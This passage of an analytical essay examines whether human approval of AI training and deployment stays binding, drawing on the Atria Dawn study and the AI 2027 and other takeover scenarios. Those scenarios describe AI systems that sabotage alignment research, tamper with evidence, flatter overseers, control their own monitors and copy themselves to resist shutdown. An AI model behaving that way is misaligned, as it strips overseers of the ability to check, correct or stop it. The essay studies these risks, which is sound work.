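According to Globaia's summary of METR's investigation at Anthropic, the company's speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

### Who decided in the Atria Dawn project

The most detailed record of who makes research decisions comes from outside the leading American companies. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes the development of an agentic language model by a team whose corresponding authors are at Fudan University in Shanghai. The team analysed 769 task records from 56 participants, together with the agents' logs. AI took part in 96.5% of the tasks for which the participants gave a clear answer.

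For each decision, participants recorded who had proposed the chosen option and who had selected it. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope, 85.5% of those about methods or parameters, and 81.9% of those about acceptance criteria, which determine when a result is good enough. AI made 6.1% to 9.2% of the final choices, depending on the type of decision.

The agents had much more influence over the options people chose from. In 55.4% of method decisions, an agent proposed and a person selected, compared with 16.9% of goal decisions. People usually kept the choice of goals even when they relied heavily on AI. Of the 151 completed tasks that participants considered impossible without AI, a person chose the final goal in 144.

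Among 22 participants, the median number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11.0 in the week to 7 August 2026 to 28.5 in the week to 4 September. *Atria Dawn* cautions against reading this as growing autonomy, arguing that people still supplied the judgement and each judgement set off more actions. That is plausible, but the team reports the shares of choices made by humans only for the project as a whole, so those shares could have fallen over the four weeks without this appearing in the reported figures.

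The record also depends on participants' own accounts, and it does not show whether they considered a choice or quickly clicked on the agent's suggestion. It mostly covers direction-setting and does not show who would have approved the main training run or the model's release, the decisions Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to hand over last.

### What the companies are aiming for

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to have an automated AI researcher working "under human supervision" by March 2028. People at the company still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. OpenAI adds that rapid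 self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome to pursue, and that whether to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices.

Pistillo and colleagues write that companies expect to complete the handover in 2027 or 2028, and cite this OpenAI statement and a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. OpenAI's target is weaker than a complete handover, in which no person would approve anything. The company could have its automated researcher in March 2028 and still require a person to approve every large training run.

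Anthropic gives no date in *When AI builds itself*, but outlines three possible futures. It considers the first, a stall in AI progress, unlikely. It thinks it is probably heading for the second, in which AI does most of the development while people set research directions and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their own successors, and people mostly move to overseeing and checking an expanding "virtual lab".

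Anthropic has since become more confident that AI will speed up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company determined it had met a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. It based this on the models it expects to build. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. A company can pass such a threshold without changing who approves its training runs.

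### Does authorization follow?

The argument from Amdahl's law is much stronger for choosing experiments than for approving training runs, because there are many more experiments. If a person took a week to approve every small experiment, research would almost stop. But a week of review before a three-month training run adds only about 8% to the time, so dropping the review saves little as long as runs remain that long. A company could get most of the available speed by delegating research choices to AI, while keeping the approval steps that matter most.

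Keeping those approvals in force is harder. Pistillo and colleagues recommend tracking how much compute agents can allocate at their own discretion. If that amount keeps growing, experiments that once needed approval from the head of research will no longer need it, even though nobody has abolished her role.

In a small example, many researchers on the *Atria Dawn* project ran coding agents in modes that skip permission checks, so that long runs would not stall while waiting for approval. *Atria Dawn* describes the resulting boundary as a product of convenience rather than a deliberate allocation of authority. Skipping a permission check on a coding agent is far less serious than letting it start a frontier training run, but Pistillo and colleagues expect the same motive to operate at every level.

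Agents that set the direction of research also influence what the approver sees. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of a misaligned agent, one with goals its developers did not intend, that steers research towards designs whose behaviour is hardest to monitor. The head of research could still refuse each training run, but every design she is shown might be hard to monitor. Approvers also tend to follow recommendations. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, an AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time.

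### Why a company might keep the final say

The most obvious reason companies might keep human approval is that they distrust the models. Pistillo and colleagues quote OpenAI admitting that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. They also report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish Anthropic's production models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist warned of the risks and hoped for a slowdown even as the company announced its progress. Companies have also held back models they judged unsafe.

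So far, though, distrust has not stopped companies from handing execution and most of the review to AI. It may have more effect on authorization, because mistakes there are harder to undo. A company can revert bad code, but it cannot recover three months of wasted compute or recall leaked model weights.

Executives also have a more selfish reason to keep control, which is to protect the company's compute. Anthropic observes that running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still uses compute. Pistillo and colleagues point out that a misaligned agent with authority over compute could divert it to improving its own hacking skills. Chief executives who leave every experiment to AI may still want to approve spending on compute, the largest item in the budget.

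Current law provides less protection. California and New York require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks or protocols, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice commit to sharing safety reports with the EU's AI Office. According to Pistillo and colleagues, existing and proposed rules mostly do not require companies to disclose specifics about how much they have handed over to AI. Two bills introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene, but would not by themselves put a person in charge of approving each training run.

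Liability could also give companies a reason to keep a human approver. After a harmful deployment, a company would probably rather show a court that a responsible executive had examined the evidence than that one AI system had approved another. However, a company worried mainly about blame might require only the executive's signature, which would keep the approval step only as a formality.

Companies could make their position clearer by publishing a list of decisions they will not delegate, however capable the agents become. Anthropic told investors in November that it was considering mandatory human review and approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but it has not yet specified which ones.

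## Approval as a formality: the race ending of AI 2027

A company can require human approval for its most important decisions without the humans ever refusing it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine a company and a government that keep approving AI proposals long after they have almost stopped rejecting any.

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who wrote another AI scenario in 2021. He worked with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander turned their material into a readable narrative. They started with the period up to mid-2025, then worked out what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more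 than 100 people.

AI 2027 splits into two endings in October 2027. Its writers first finished the race ending, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote a more hopeful one from the same starting point. The race ending is therefore closer to a forecast, but a loose one. They recommend neither ending as a plan, although they think slowing down is the better choice. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence and that their median estimates were later. They also thought that progress during 2027 could be about five times slower or faster than in the story. They compare guessing the AI systems' strategy after the split to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, but guessing how a committee of officials and executives would vote is a more ordinary problem.

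The main company is OpenBrain, a fictional American developer whose competitors start out three to nine months behind. Its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain's models run from Agent-0 to Agent-5, and from Agent-1 onwards each one helps build the next.

### Permissions that lapse early

The first approval step in the story appears in mid-2025, when AI assistants ask users to confirm each purchase, and most people want it that way. Over the next few years the assistants become more reliable, and users let small purchases go through automatically. This is sensible enough, since a mistaken burrito order costs little. But OpenBrain's executives and the government later apply the same reasoning, that a good record justifies fewer checks, to decisions where a mistake could be irreversible.

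One approval step at OpenBrain fades because training becomes almost continuous. From January 2027, the company updates Agent-2 every day. Starting a large training run is normally a go/no-go decision, but executives have no obvious moment to make it when a model never finishes training. In June, OpenBrain chooses near-continuous reinforcement learning over new giant runs. The decision does not disappear completely, because Agent-4 later needs about three weeks on a large part of the company's computers.

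OpenBrain's definition of deployment removes another check. The company has promised to share its models with the UK's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it counts only external deployment. It keeps its best models in-house, so the British government remains uninformed about them.

OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from the public. It cites the danger that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped, but it also wants to focus on using the model for its own research. The decision limits knowledge of Agent-2's full abilities to 250 people, plus some Chinese spies, so few people in a position to object know enough to do so. Fifty of the 250 are government officials. Of the 200 from OpenBrain, 140 work on making models more capable and ten work on alignment, which means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

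### The President leaves OpenBrain in charge

In February 2027, OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the US government. Kokotajlo and colleagues regard the executive branch as practically the only body that could still stop the company, because Congress and the courts are too slow and know too little. Someone suggests nationalising OpenBrain, and a staff member sends the President a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. He defers to his advisers from the technology industry, who argue that nationalisation would destroy the source of the country's advantage. The only change he makes is to add security requirements to OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense. China steals Agent-2 soon afterwards.

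The President could have stopped OpenBrain, but the company did not need his approval to continue. His power to intervene differed from an approval step because work would go on if he did nothing. Most human decisions before October work this way. When the safety team has doubts about Agent-3 in April, the prevailing view in the company is that sceptics must prove their case. A binding approval step would put that burden on the people who want to go ahead.

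The new security rules also remove some people who are likely to object. In May, everyone who works on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance. The company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they will leak information. It can do without them because AI already does so much of the work.

### Researchers who cannot keep up

Agent-3, which arrives in March, writes code better than any human. People need several days to check what it does in one day. Agent-2 helps them, which makes the workload manageable but leaves them relying on one AI system's assessment of another. Agent-3 passes honesty tests on well-defined technical problems, where researchers can check the answers, but it still tells people what they want to hear on more philosophical questions. When asked about the race, it mentions serious theoretical concerns and concludes that current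 methods seem to be working.

By June, most people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute anything useful. Some do not realise this and hinder their AI teams by micromanaging them, while others watch the performance figures rise. When the researchers suggest an idea, the agents often reply that they tested it thoroughly three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. The best researchers take shifts around the clock to keep up. Their judgement still matters, and the company's research would slow by half if it removed humans entirely.

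Over the following months, OpenBrain's leaders also consult Agent-3 about allocating resources and dealing with the government. They are sceptical at first, but defer to it more as its short-term advice turns out well. Agent-3's habit of flattery makes its advice less useful on decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate, so its short-term record is a poor guide to how far they should trust it on those decisions.

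In July, OpenBrain releases a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, to the public. External evaluators receive it one week before the release, and their preliminary results suggest that it would be extremely dangerous if terrorists obtained a copy of the model. OpenBrain releases it anyway but keeps it on its own servers, where the model's safeguards hold up well. The evaluators can report their findings, but nothing in the story gives them the power to delay the release.

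### The request to shelve Agent-4

By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking at about 50 times human speed, and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. AI 2027 compares the company's human staff to a board of directors that can barely follow what the organisation beneath it is doing.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks much more than honesty, and it treats the company's rules as an annoying constraint. Agent-3 notices signs that Agent-4 may be sabotaging some of the alignment research, and the human researchers circulate a memo about them. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 until they have tested it further, and to have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement, even if that model is less capable.

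OpenBrain's leaders are interested in shelving Agent-4, but they hesitate, and keep using it in the meantime, because the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. Shelving it would also disrupt the company, since by then Agent-4 has significant control over daily operations and handles cybersecurity.

In October, a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House worries about misalignment, job losses and the power of a single private company. It expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. It also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs off after intense protests by company employees. The administration then tells the public that OpenBrain was out of control but now has the oversight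 it needed.

### The arguments and the vote

The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on a model that may be misaligned, and that continuing to trust it creates a serious risk of an AI takeover.

Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive. Some of them think even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm in a secure data centre with Agent-3 monitoring it. They also warn that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

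In earlier experiments, OpenBrain's alignment team deliberately created misaligned models and found reasonably clear evidence that such a model would stay undetectably misaligned through training. The committee should therefore expect inconclusive evidence whether or not Agent-4 is safe, which weakens the argument that the evidence is inconclusive. The experiments also weaken the case for the compromise, which relies on more training and monitoring.

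The argument about China is stronger, but it does not rule out a short delay. With DeepCent two months behind, a one-month pause would leave OpenBrain about a month ahead. But the safety team cannot promise to finish in a month. It wants time for open-ended tests and then for a new model, and at its current pace OpenBrain would lose a year of ordinary algorithmic progress for each week it waited.

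The committee votes 6–4 to continue. AI 2027 does not say how the ten votes divide between company and government, so it is hard to tell whether OpenBrain's executives outvoted the officials. If two members of the majority had switched sides, the committee would have voted 6–4 to slow down, which is how the other ending begins.

### Permission on Agent-5's evidence

After the vote, OpenBrain announces additional safety measures, but in practice it makes a few quick fixes, including an edit to the Spec and some retraining. The warning signs disappear, and the company's leaders are easily convinced that they have dealt with the risk. The safety team keeps looking for problems, but the company ignores its urgent memos, as it already ignores many others.

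Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the Spec. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November, "after some debate on alignment and control issues". This may be the most consequential go/no-go decision in the race ending, but AI 2027 describes it in one sentence, with no mention of a committee vote.

Agent-5 next seeks more autonomy. It understands what would make the committee stop and what would make the members more trusting, and it controls the evidence they see accordingly. It offers to improve power plants and data centres, develop profitable products, lobby the government on OpenBrain's behalf and help the military defeat China. The committee is jubilant and gives Agent-5 more autonomy in all these areas.

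The committee members keep the monitoring system, but Agent-5 designed much of it. The obsolete Agent-2 does most of the monitoring because the company finds it hard to justify paying more for Agent-3 or Agent-4, which are less capable than Agent-5. The committee can truthfully say that it approved with a condition, but that condition no longer protects anyone.

China is now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' argument that AI systems are misaligned, so it offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development. Most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he should not stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

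In December, cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress get direct access to Agent-5, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. The people who decide how much freedom to give Agent-5 now depend on its advice. Those who refuse to use it lose out to rivals who use it. Humans could probably still switch it off, so Agent-5 mostly follows the rules. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

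### Approval in 2028 and after

By mid-2028, Agent-5 has nearly complete autonomy and controls all of OpenBrain's compute. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the authorities almost always accept its recommendations, and the monitoring no longer works. The head of research in the earlier example could refuse a request for chips because only she could reassign them, whereas Agent-5 already has the chips when it asks.

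The company then releases Agent-5 to the public based on a safety case showing that it would always refuse malicious requests. According to a note in the story, this safety case is true. But it covers only misuse by people, not the danger from Agent-5's own goals. A reviewer could therefore check every step, find no mistake and still approve a disastrous release. The remaining sceptics object that superintelligent AI systems wrote the safety cases, and believe they have found subtly flawed assumptions in them. Their opponents answer that the cases are fairly convincing and that nothing bad has happened.

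In some places approval disappears. Military commanders overcome their discomfort with taking humans out of the loop because Agent-5 has convinced them that China is building terrifying new weapons. The US and China both set up special economic zones for new factories, where AI does the central planning and governments waive the usual regulations.

In the race ending of AI 2027, leaders and managers still have their titles and do their jobs in late 2029, but those jobs no longer matter. The American and Chinese AI systems have agreed on a joint successor, Consensus-1, which easily gets permission to expand into areas where people used to live. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone. The story ends with bioengineered, human-like creatures that sit in something like offices, look at reports and excitedly approve of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

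### Which conditions fail

The table below applies the four conditions for binding approval to five decisions in the story. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not rate the decisions this way, so some entries are matters of judgement.

| Decision | Usable evidence | Enough time | Power to refuse | Refusal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationalise OpenBrain? (February 2027) | Partly, from OpenBrain and industry advisers | Probably | Yes | Probably |
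| Shelve Agent-4? (September 2027) | Partly, warning signs but no proof | Doubtful | Leaders have it, the safety team does not | Probably |
| Keep using Agent-4? (October 2027) | Partly, with both sides heard | Doubtful | Yes | Probably |
| Give Agent-5 more autonomy? (November 2027) | No, Agent-5 controls it | Doubtful | Yes | Probably |
| Agent-5's high-level requests (mid-2028) | No | No | On paper | No |

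The October vote comes closest to binding approval. The members hear a case against Agent-4 that humans put together, and four of them vote to stop. A month later, the committee has the same formal power but no independent evidence. A refusal would still be enforceable until about the end of the year.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) summarises the story as one in which human researchers become powerless spectators while the AI maintains an "illusion of control". That description fits 2028, but in October 2027 the control is still partly real, because the committee could vote to stop using Agent-4 and chooses not to.

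### Why the committee agrees

Kokotajlo and colleagues think Agent-5 can win over the committee without extraordinary powers of persuasion, because the members have already decided that things are probably fine, nothing bad has happened since, and China is only a few months behind.

The first reason is that the members have already put their trust in Agent-4. To refuse Agent-5, they would have to reopen their decision to keep Agent-4, and perhaps admit that they were wrong. AI 2027 places that decision "months ago", although by the story's own dates it is more like a few weeks old. The members are even less likely to reverse such a recent decision, but they also have hardly any track record on which to base their confidence.

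The lack of visible harm is poor evidence that an AI system is safe, because a dangerous system that avoids detection looks the same. The lack of harm could still persuade people. In AI 2027, warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes have not come true, so the public discounts the next warning too.

Rivalry with DeepCent leads OpenBrain's leaders to decide against a pause whatever the size of their lead. In October, with DeepCent two months behind, a pause seems too risky. In November, DeepCent is three months behind and willing to negotiate, and a pause seems unnecessary. A longer lead should make caution less risky, but the leaders treat it as proof that their strategy is working, so an approver who would refuse only once the race was safely won might never refuse.

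These motives are believable, but Sarma and colleagues report that sceptics of such scenarios argue that a string of individually plausible steps can produce an implausible whole. If a story depended on ten independent decisions, each with an 80% chance of going as described, the full sequence would have only about an 11% chance. But the decisions at OpenBrain are not independent, because leaders who give way to the fear of China in September will probably do so again in October and November. This makes the sequence more likely than it would be if the decisions were independent. Many other sequences would also end with approvers who never refuse.

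A more serious weakness is that the later part of the story assumes Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans and controls what they see. Given those assumptions, their agreement is hardly surprising. Someone who doubts that an AI could become so persuasive, or that a company would let it control the evidence, has little reason to accept the scenes from November onwards. The October vote depends less on those assumptions, because human researchers and executives with familiar motives make the case for continuing.

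The cautious side would probably find the vote harder to win if OpenBrain's American competitors were closer. Several American companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, so the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong domestic rivals, each only a month behind. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* is based on a contract with OpenBrain alone, so a committee like it could stop one company while the other two carried on.

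### Two other takeover scenarios

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025), an AI system called U3 secretly takes control of its creators' infrastructure and sabotages their safety measures before it spreads around the world. This undermines the last of the four conditions, because an order to stop achieves nothing if U3 controls the computers that have to carry it out. Agent-5 gains similar control less directly, getting much of it by asking for it.

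The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, comes closer to *AI 2027* in its treatment of human sign-off. Its *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) sets out five scenarios, including one called "Take-off". According to the centre's *The future of AI*, policymakers can use the scenarios to stress-test their plans, so "Take-off" is more a planning aid than a prediction.

In "Take-off", some employees of FrontierAI, a leading American company, grow uneasy in late 2027 because their models seem too perfect. They suspect that the models have learned to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Executives dismiss the concern because the systems work and progress is accelerating. Researchers who ask questions face delayed security clearances, subtle demotions or poor performance reviews, and most of those who stay fall silent. The scenario has no equivalent of the Oversight Committee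 and no vote.

During 2028, even senior engineers start to defer to the company's AI system, Pantheon, and the chief executive consults it on strategy. When the President asks him to release Pantheon to the public, he resists until Pantheon changes his mind. By 2030, AI systems run entire organisations. People still hold leadership positions, but in practice their job is to approve what the AI recommends. A year earlier they still sometimes overruled it, but they have stopped because they have learned that it is nearly always right.

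An approver who finds that her objections are usually mistaken should make fewer of them, and she has a better reason to agree than OpenBrain's committee does. But she learns this from ordinary decisions, whose results she can see, and she can infer little from them about a rare decision in which the AI's interests conflict with hers.

Özcan and colleagues describe two futures from this point. In one, the AI systems mostly act in line with human welfare, governments retain some control, and by 2032 humanity deliberately slows progress to decide what kind of future it wants. In the other, most of the advanced systems had only pretended to be aligned, and in early 2032 they begin to seize power by killing or extorting political and corporate leaders. In 2030, leaders in both futures approve nearly everything, and no one could tell from their approvals which future they are in.

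## Approval that stops a model: the slowdown ending of AI 2027

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the Oversight Committee hears the same arguments about Agent-4 as in the race ending but votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the different result to public pressure and the members' fear that the model is misaligned. OpenBrain carries out the decision, so the committee's approval is binding for a few months. By the following April, the company is again pushing ahead with a model that its staff cannot check for themselves.

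### From restriction to shutdown

Agent-4 keeps running after the vote because the faction that wants to keep racing is still strong. OpenBrain starts by locking the shared memory through which half a million copies of the model exchange thoughts. The copies now have to write to each other in English, and weaker models can read every message. With these models' help, the alignment team finds lies that Agent-4 has told and trains a lie detector on them. OpenBrain's earlier lie detectors raised so many false alarms that the company ignored them.

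OpenBrain also vets and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. It had only about ten of its own, so its expertise grows fivefold, and the newcomers are less prone to the company's groupthink. The enlarged team isolates versions of Agent-4 saved one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and asks each one the same questions about its research. Every version claims the work is too complicated for humans to understand. But the questioners are experts in the subject, and when they press for details, the versions contradict each other.

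The team works out that Agent-4 had mostly learned how to interpret neural networks. It had hidden the discovery so that it could give the next model its own goals instead of those in the Spec. This evidence finally convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down, although Kokotajlo and colleagues remark that most people would have needed far less.

The committee has none of this evidence when it votes. It restricts Agent-4 on suspicion, and the proof emerges because the isolated copies can no longer coordinate their answers. In the race ending, the leaders treat inconclusive evidence as a reason to continue, so they never run the test that would have settled the question. A partial refusal can therefore help approvers decide whether to refuse completely. It is also riskier than an immediate shutdown, because Agent-4 learns it is under suspicion while it is still running.

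### A slower replacement

OpenBrain restarts older models such as Agent-3 and trains a replacement, Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English. The company avoids training Safer-1 to make that reasoning look good. Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training otherwise rewards much the same behaviour as before, but researchers would notice any substantial plotting.

Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70, while Safer-1 manages only a factor of 20. OpenBrain no longer trusts Agent-4 but still uses it to help train Safer-1, because unassisted humans could hardly keep up with research at that pace. The company thinks it can keep Agent-4 under control while using it this way.

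By December 2027, DeepCent has caught up and OpenBrain has lost its lead. In January, the next model, Safer-2, is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. The refusal has therefore set OpenBrain back about three months, but its new model is aligned and people can still read the model's reasoning. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending.

### More compute by presidential order

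In November, the President tries to protect OpenBrain's shrinking lead by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the advanced AI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and sells OpenBrain most of their compute. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. The US has about 70% in total, but the rest of the American compute is scattered among small clusters, in critical use or too hard to secure.

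Each company normally approves how its own compute is divided. In the slowdown ending, the President decides this for most of the American industry at once. Caution then puts OpenBrain at less of a competitive disadvantage, because it can run a slower, more readable model and still compete with DeepCent, and no American rival can overtake it while it waits. But consolidating the compute leaves the US with a single group of approvers. If they wrongly approve a dangerous model, no other American company will have developed a comparable one more carefully.

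The plan works in the story because the heads of the other companies cooperate. They don't sue, they accept token payments for their compute, and in return they get positions in the merged project. Without their consent, the President could face a long legal fight. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that a literal reading of the Act appears to allow such measures, but that their feasibility is in dispute, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

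### Who may change the Spec

An AI that reliably follows orders could give enormous power to whoever issues them. OpenBrain's Spec is vague about who gives the orders, but seems to put the company's leaders at the top, and a few of those leaders fantasise about taking over the world. A small group of executives and security staff could secretly add instructions to the Spec that make future models loyal to them. The models would appear to obey the company and the government while working for the group.

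A chief executive might not even need to edit the Spec. If it tells the models to obey him, he could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think would probably be legal. To prevent a seizure of power by a few members, the committee adopts several rules:

- Any change to the Spec needs sign-off from the full committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President.
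- Orders that the committee has formally approved take priority over those of individual project leaders.
- The models should not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AI systems.
- All committee members, their staff and their AI assistants can read the logs of every interaction with the models, apart from consumer data.

Kokotajlo and colleagues do not specify whether "full" sign-off has to be unanimous. If it does, any of up to 20 people could block a change, which would make a takeover harder but could also delay an urgent correction. The rules also depend partly on the models' willingness to refuse unapproved orders, and Safer-1 is still misaligned when the committee adopts the rules. Its readable reasoning provides some protection, since a hidden loyalty would probably show up in it.

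Safer-3, the successor to Safer-2, could be the world's best campaign adviser in the 2028 election, but the rule about logs prevents committee members from consulting it in secret. The members support different candidates, but they agree to give both major parties equal access, partly out of principle and partly because any member could expose an unfair arrangement.

These rules protect the committee's members from each other but give the public no protection from the committee. In its summary, the AI Futures Project labels this ending "OpenBrain Committee takeover", although the committee mostly uses its power well. When the opposition candidate demands that Congress control the AI, the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing the group's later work in 2026, describe AI 2027 as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration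 of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues are less definite that the concentration of power is irreversible. They expect the committee either to surrender its power to democratic institutions eventually or to use AI to keep it, and find both plausible.

### Permission again by April 2028

As OpenBrain rebuilds its lead, its staff lose the ability to check the models directly.

| Model | Date | Speed-up of AI research | How people can check it |
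|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | October 2027 | 70 times | Hardly at all until the committee restricts it |
| Safer-1 | October 2027 | 20 times | By reading its reasoning |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | Similar to Agent-4 in October | By reading its reasoning |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | 200 times | Mostly through Safer-2 |
| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Not stated | Through tests and a safety case, mostly written by AI |

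By February, OpenBrain's chief executive runs most of his decisions by Safer-3, and the President asks it about geopolitics. It gives the President three broad strategies: hold back and let China get ahead, race hard, or make a deal. After consulting his advisers and the committee, the President chooses to race.

Safer-4, which arrives in April, is vastly smarter than the best humans in every field. Almost a million AI researchers now work at 40 times human speed. The safety case seems to hold up, and the tests suggest current methods would catch a model working against its developers. But AI systems wrote most of the safety case and the tests, and the alignment team knows that if Safer-4 is misaligned, they will not find out until it is too late. Some staff beg for more time. OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. AI 2027 does not describe a committee vote on the decision.

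This approval has a better basis than OpenBrain's approval of Agent-5 in the race ending. The company started with a model whose reasoning people could read, and each model since has helped check its successor. People also read the experiment reports and safety cases and argue about them, because they do not fully trust the AI. If Safer-2 is aligned, its opinion of Safer-3 is useful evidence. But an error that everyone missed early on could affect every later model, and the staff who want to look for one cannot make the company wait.

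Delay has also become riskier for OpenBrain. In October 2027, it was two months ahead and could have paused briefly without losing its lead. By February 2028, DeepCent's model speeds up research 150 times, so DeepCent would make nearly three years' worth of ordinary progress during a one-week pause. OpenBrain is faster still, but its leaders now have to weigh any review against the progress DeepCent would make in the meantime.

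### An optimistic forecast

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control, not as a recommendation. They reject many of the choices in it and call its assumptions about technical alignment optimistic. In their view, humanity muddles through thanks to luck, intense technical effort and virtuous people who win power struggles. They add that many people, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like this. Their own recommendation came later, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which calls for a "verified slowdown" by the US and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

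*Thoughts on AI 2027*, one researcher's response published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending the only realistic path and describes the slowdown as full of "wildly optimistic miracles". The researcher finds the Oversight Committee plausible, so the doubt is mostly about how well things go after its vote.

The slowdown ending needs a lot to go well. OpenBrain has to align Safer-2 within about three months of the vote, its domestic competitors have to give up their projects without resisting, and Agent-4 has to accept its shutdown.

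### When the model does not comply

In his comments on *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, Kokotajlo admits it is a flaw that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending when humans decide to shut it down. He thinks it would realistically find some way to resist. The follow-up explores what might happen if it did, in a world where OpenBrain also has close American competitors.

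This time the President makes the decision. He first orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, a model from the rival company Elaris Labs, to test each other's alignment under government supervision. Human scientists find the results ambiguous, partly because Agent-4 has tampered with the evidence. But the government's report warns that further training would probably not fix a misaligned model, so developers would have to start again with a new one. The President decides he cannot let Agent-4 keep operating when it is more likely than not misaligned, and orders OpenBrain to terminate every copy.

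Agent-4 has anticipated the order and made sure that copies of itself will survive elsewhere. OpenBrain carries out the order, but Agent-4 keeps operating beyond the company's control, and more than a dozen foreign governments begin to use it. The President has evidence, authority and a company that obeys him, but his refusal does not fully take effect because it reaches only the computers under American control.

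In the follow-up, he then uses the Defense Production Act to make OpenBrain sell most of its compute to Elaris Labs, whose model looks more trustworthy. In AI 2027, by contrast, the company that built the misaligned model receives its competitors' compute under the act. A new Oversight Committee takes charge of decisions important to national security, and close American allies vote on a few of the most serious ones. The crisis ends when the AI systems negotiate a settlement among themselves, in which humanity loses three-quarters of the resources in space.

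The follow-up is one imagined case, so it cannot show how likely a model is to resist, and Kokotajlo finds its events a bit too fast and too optimistic. Whatever the details, a vote to shut down a model works only if people still control the systems that carry out the order, and they may have given up that control through earlier, less dramatic approvals. In AI 2027, Agent-4 already handles OpenBrain's cybersecurity when the safety team first asks to shelve the model.

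### Powers to stop a project

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what a body like the Oversight Committee would need if the US government brought the development of artificial general intelligence into a single project. She takes no position on whether that is likely or desirable. Her proposal draws on interviews with experts and centres on a civilian-led board of people qualified to judge AI risks, to which Congress would give binding authority. The board would decide whether to train a large model at a new scale of compute and whether staff may use a model for particular kinds of research. It would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors working on site.

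The board would vote before and after the main training run, before internal deployment, and whenever a model gets access to more systems, data or compute. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case and win a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify how large. If it were two-thirds, a ten-member board would need seven votes to proceed, so the 6–4 vote in the race ending would have stopped Agent-4, while a three-fifths rule would have allowed it to continue. Under either rule, a team that could not make its case would have to stop, so the staff who beg for more time in April 2028 would not have to prove that Safer-4 was dangerous.

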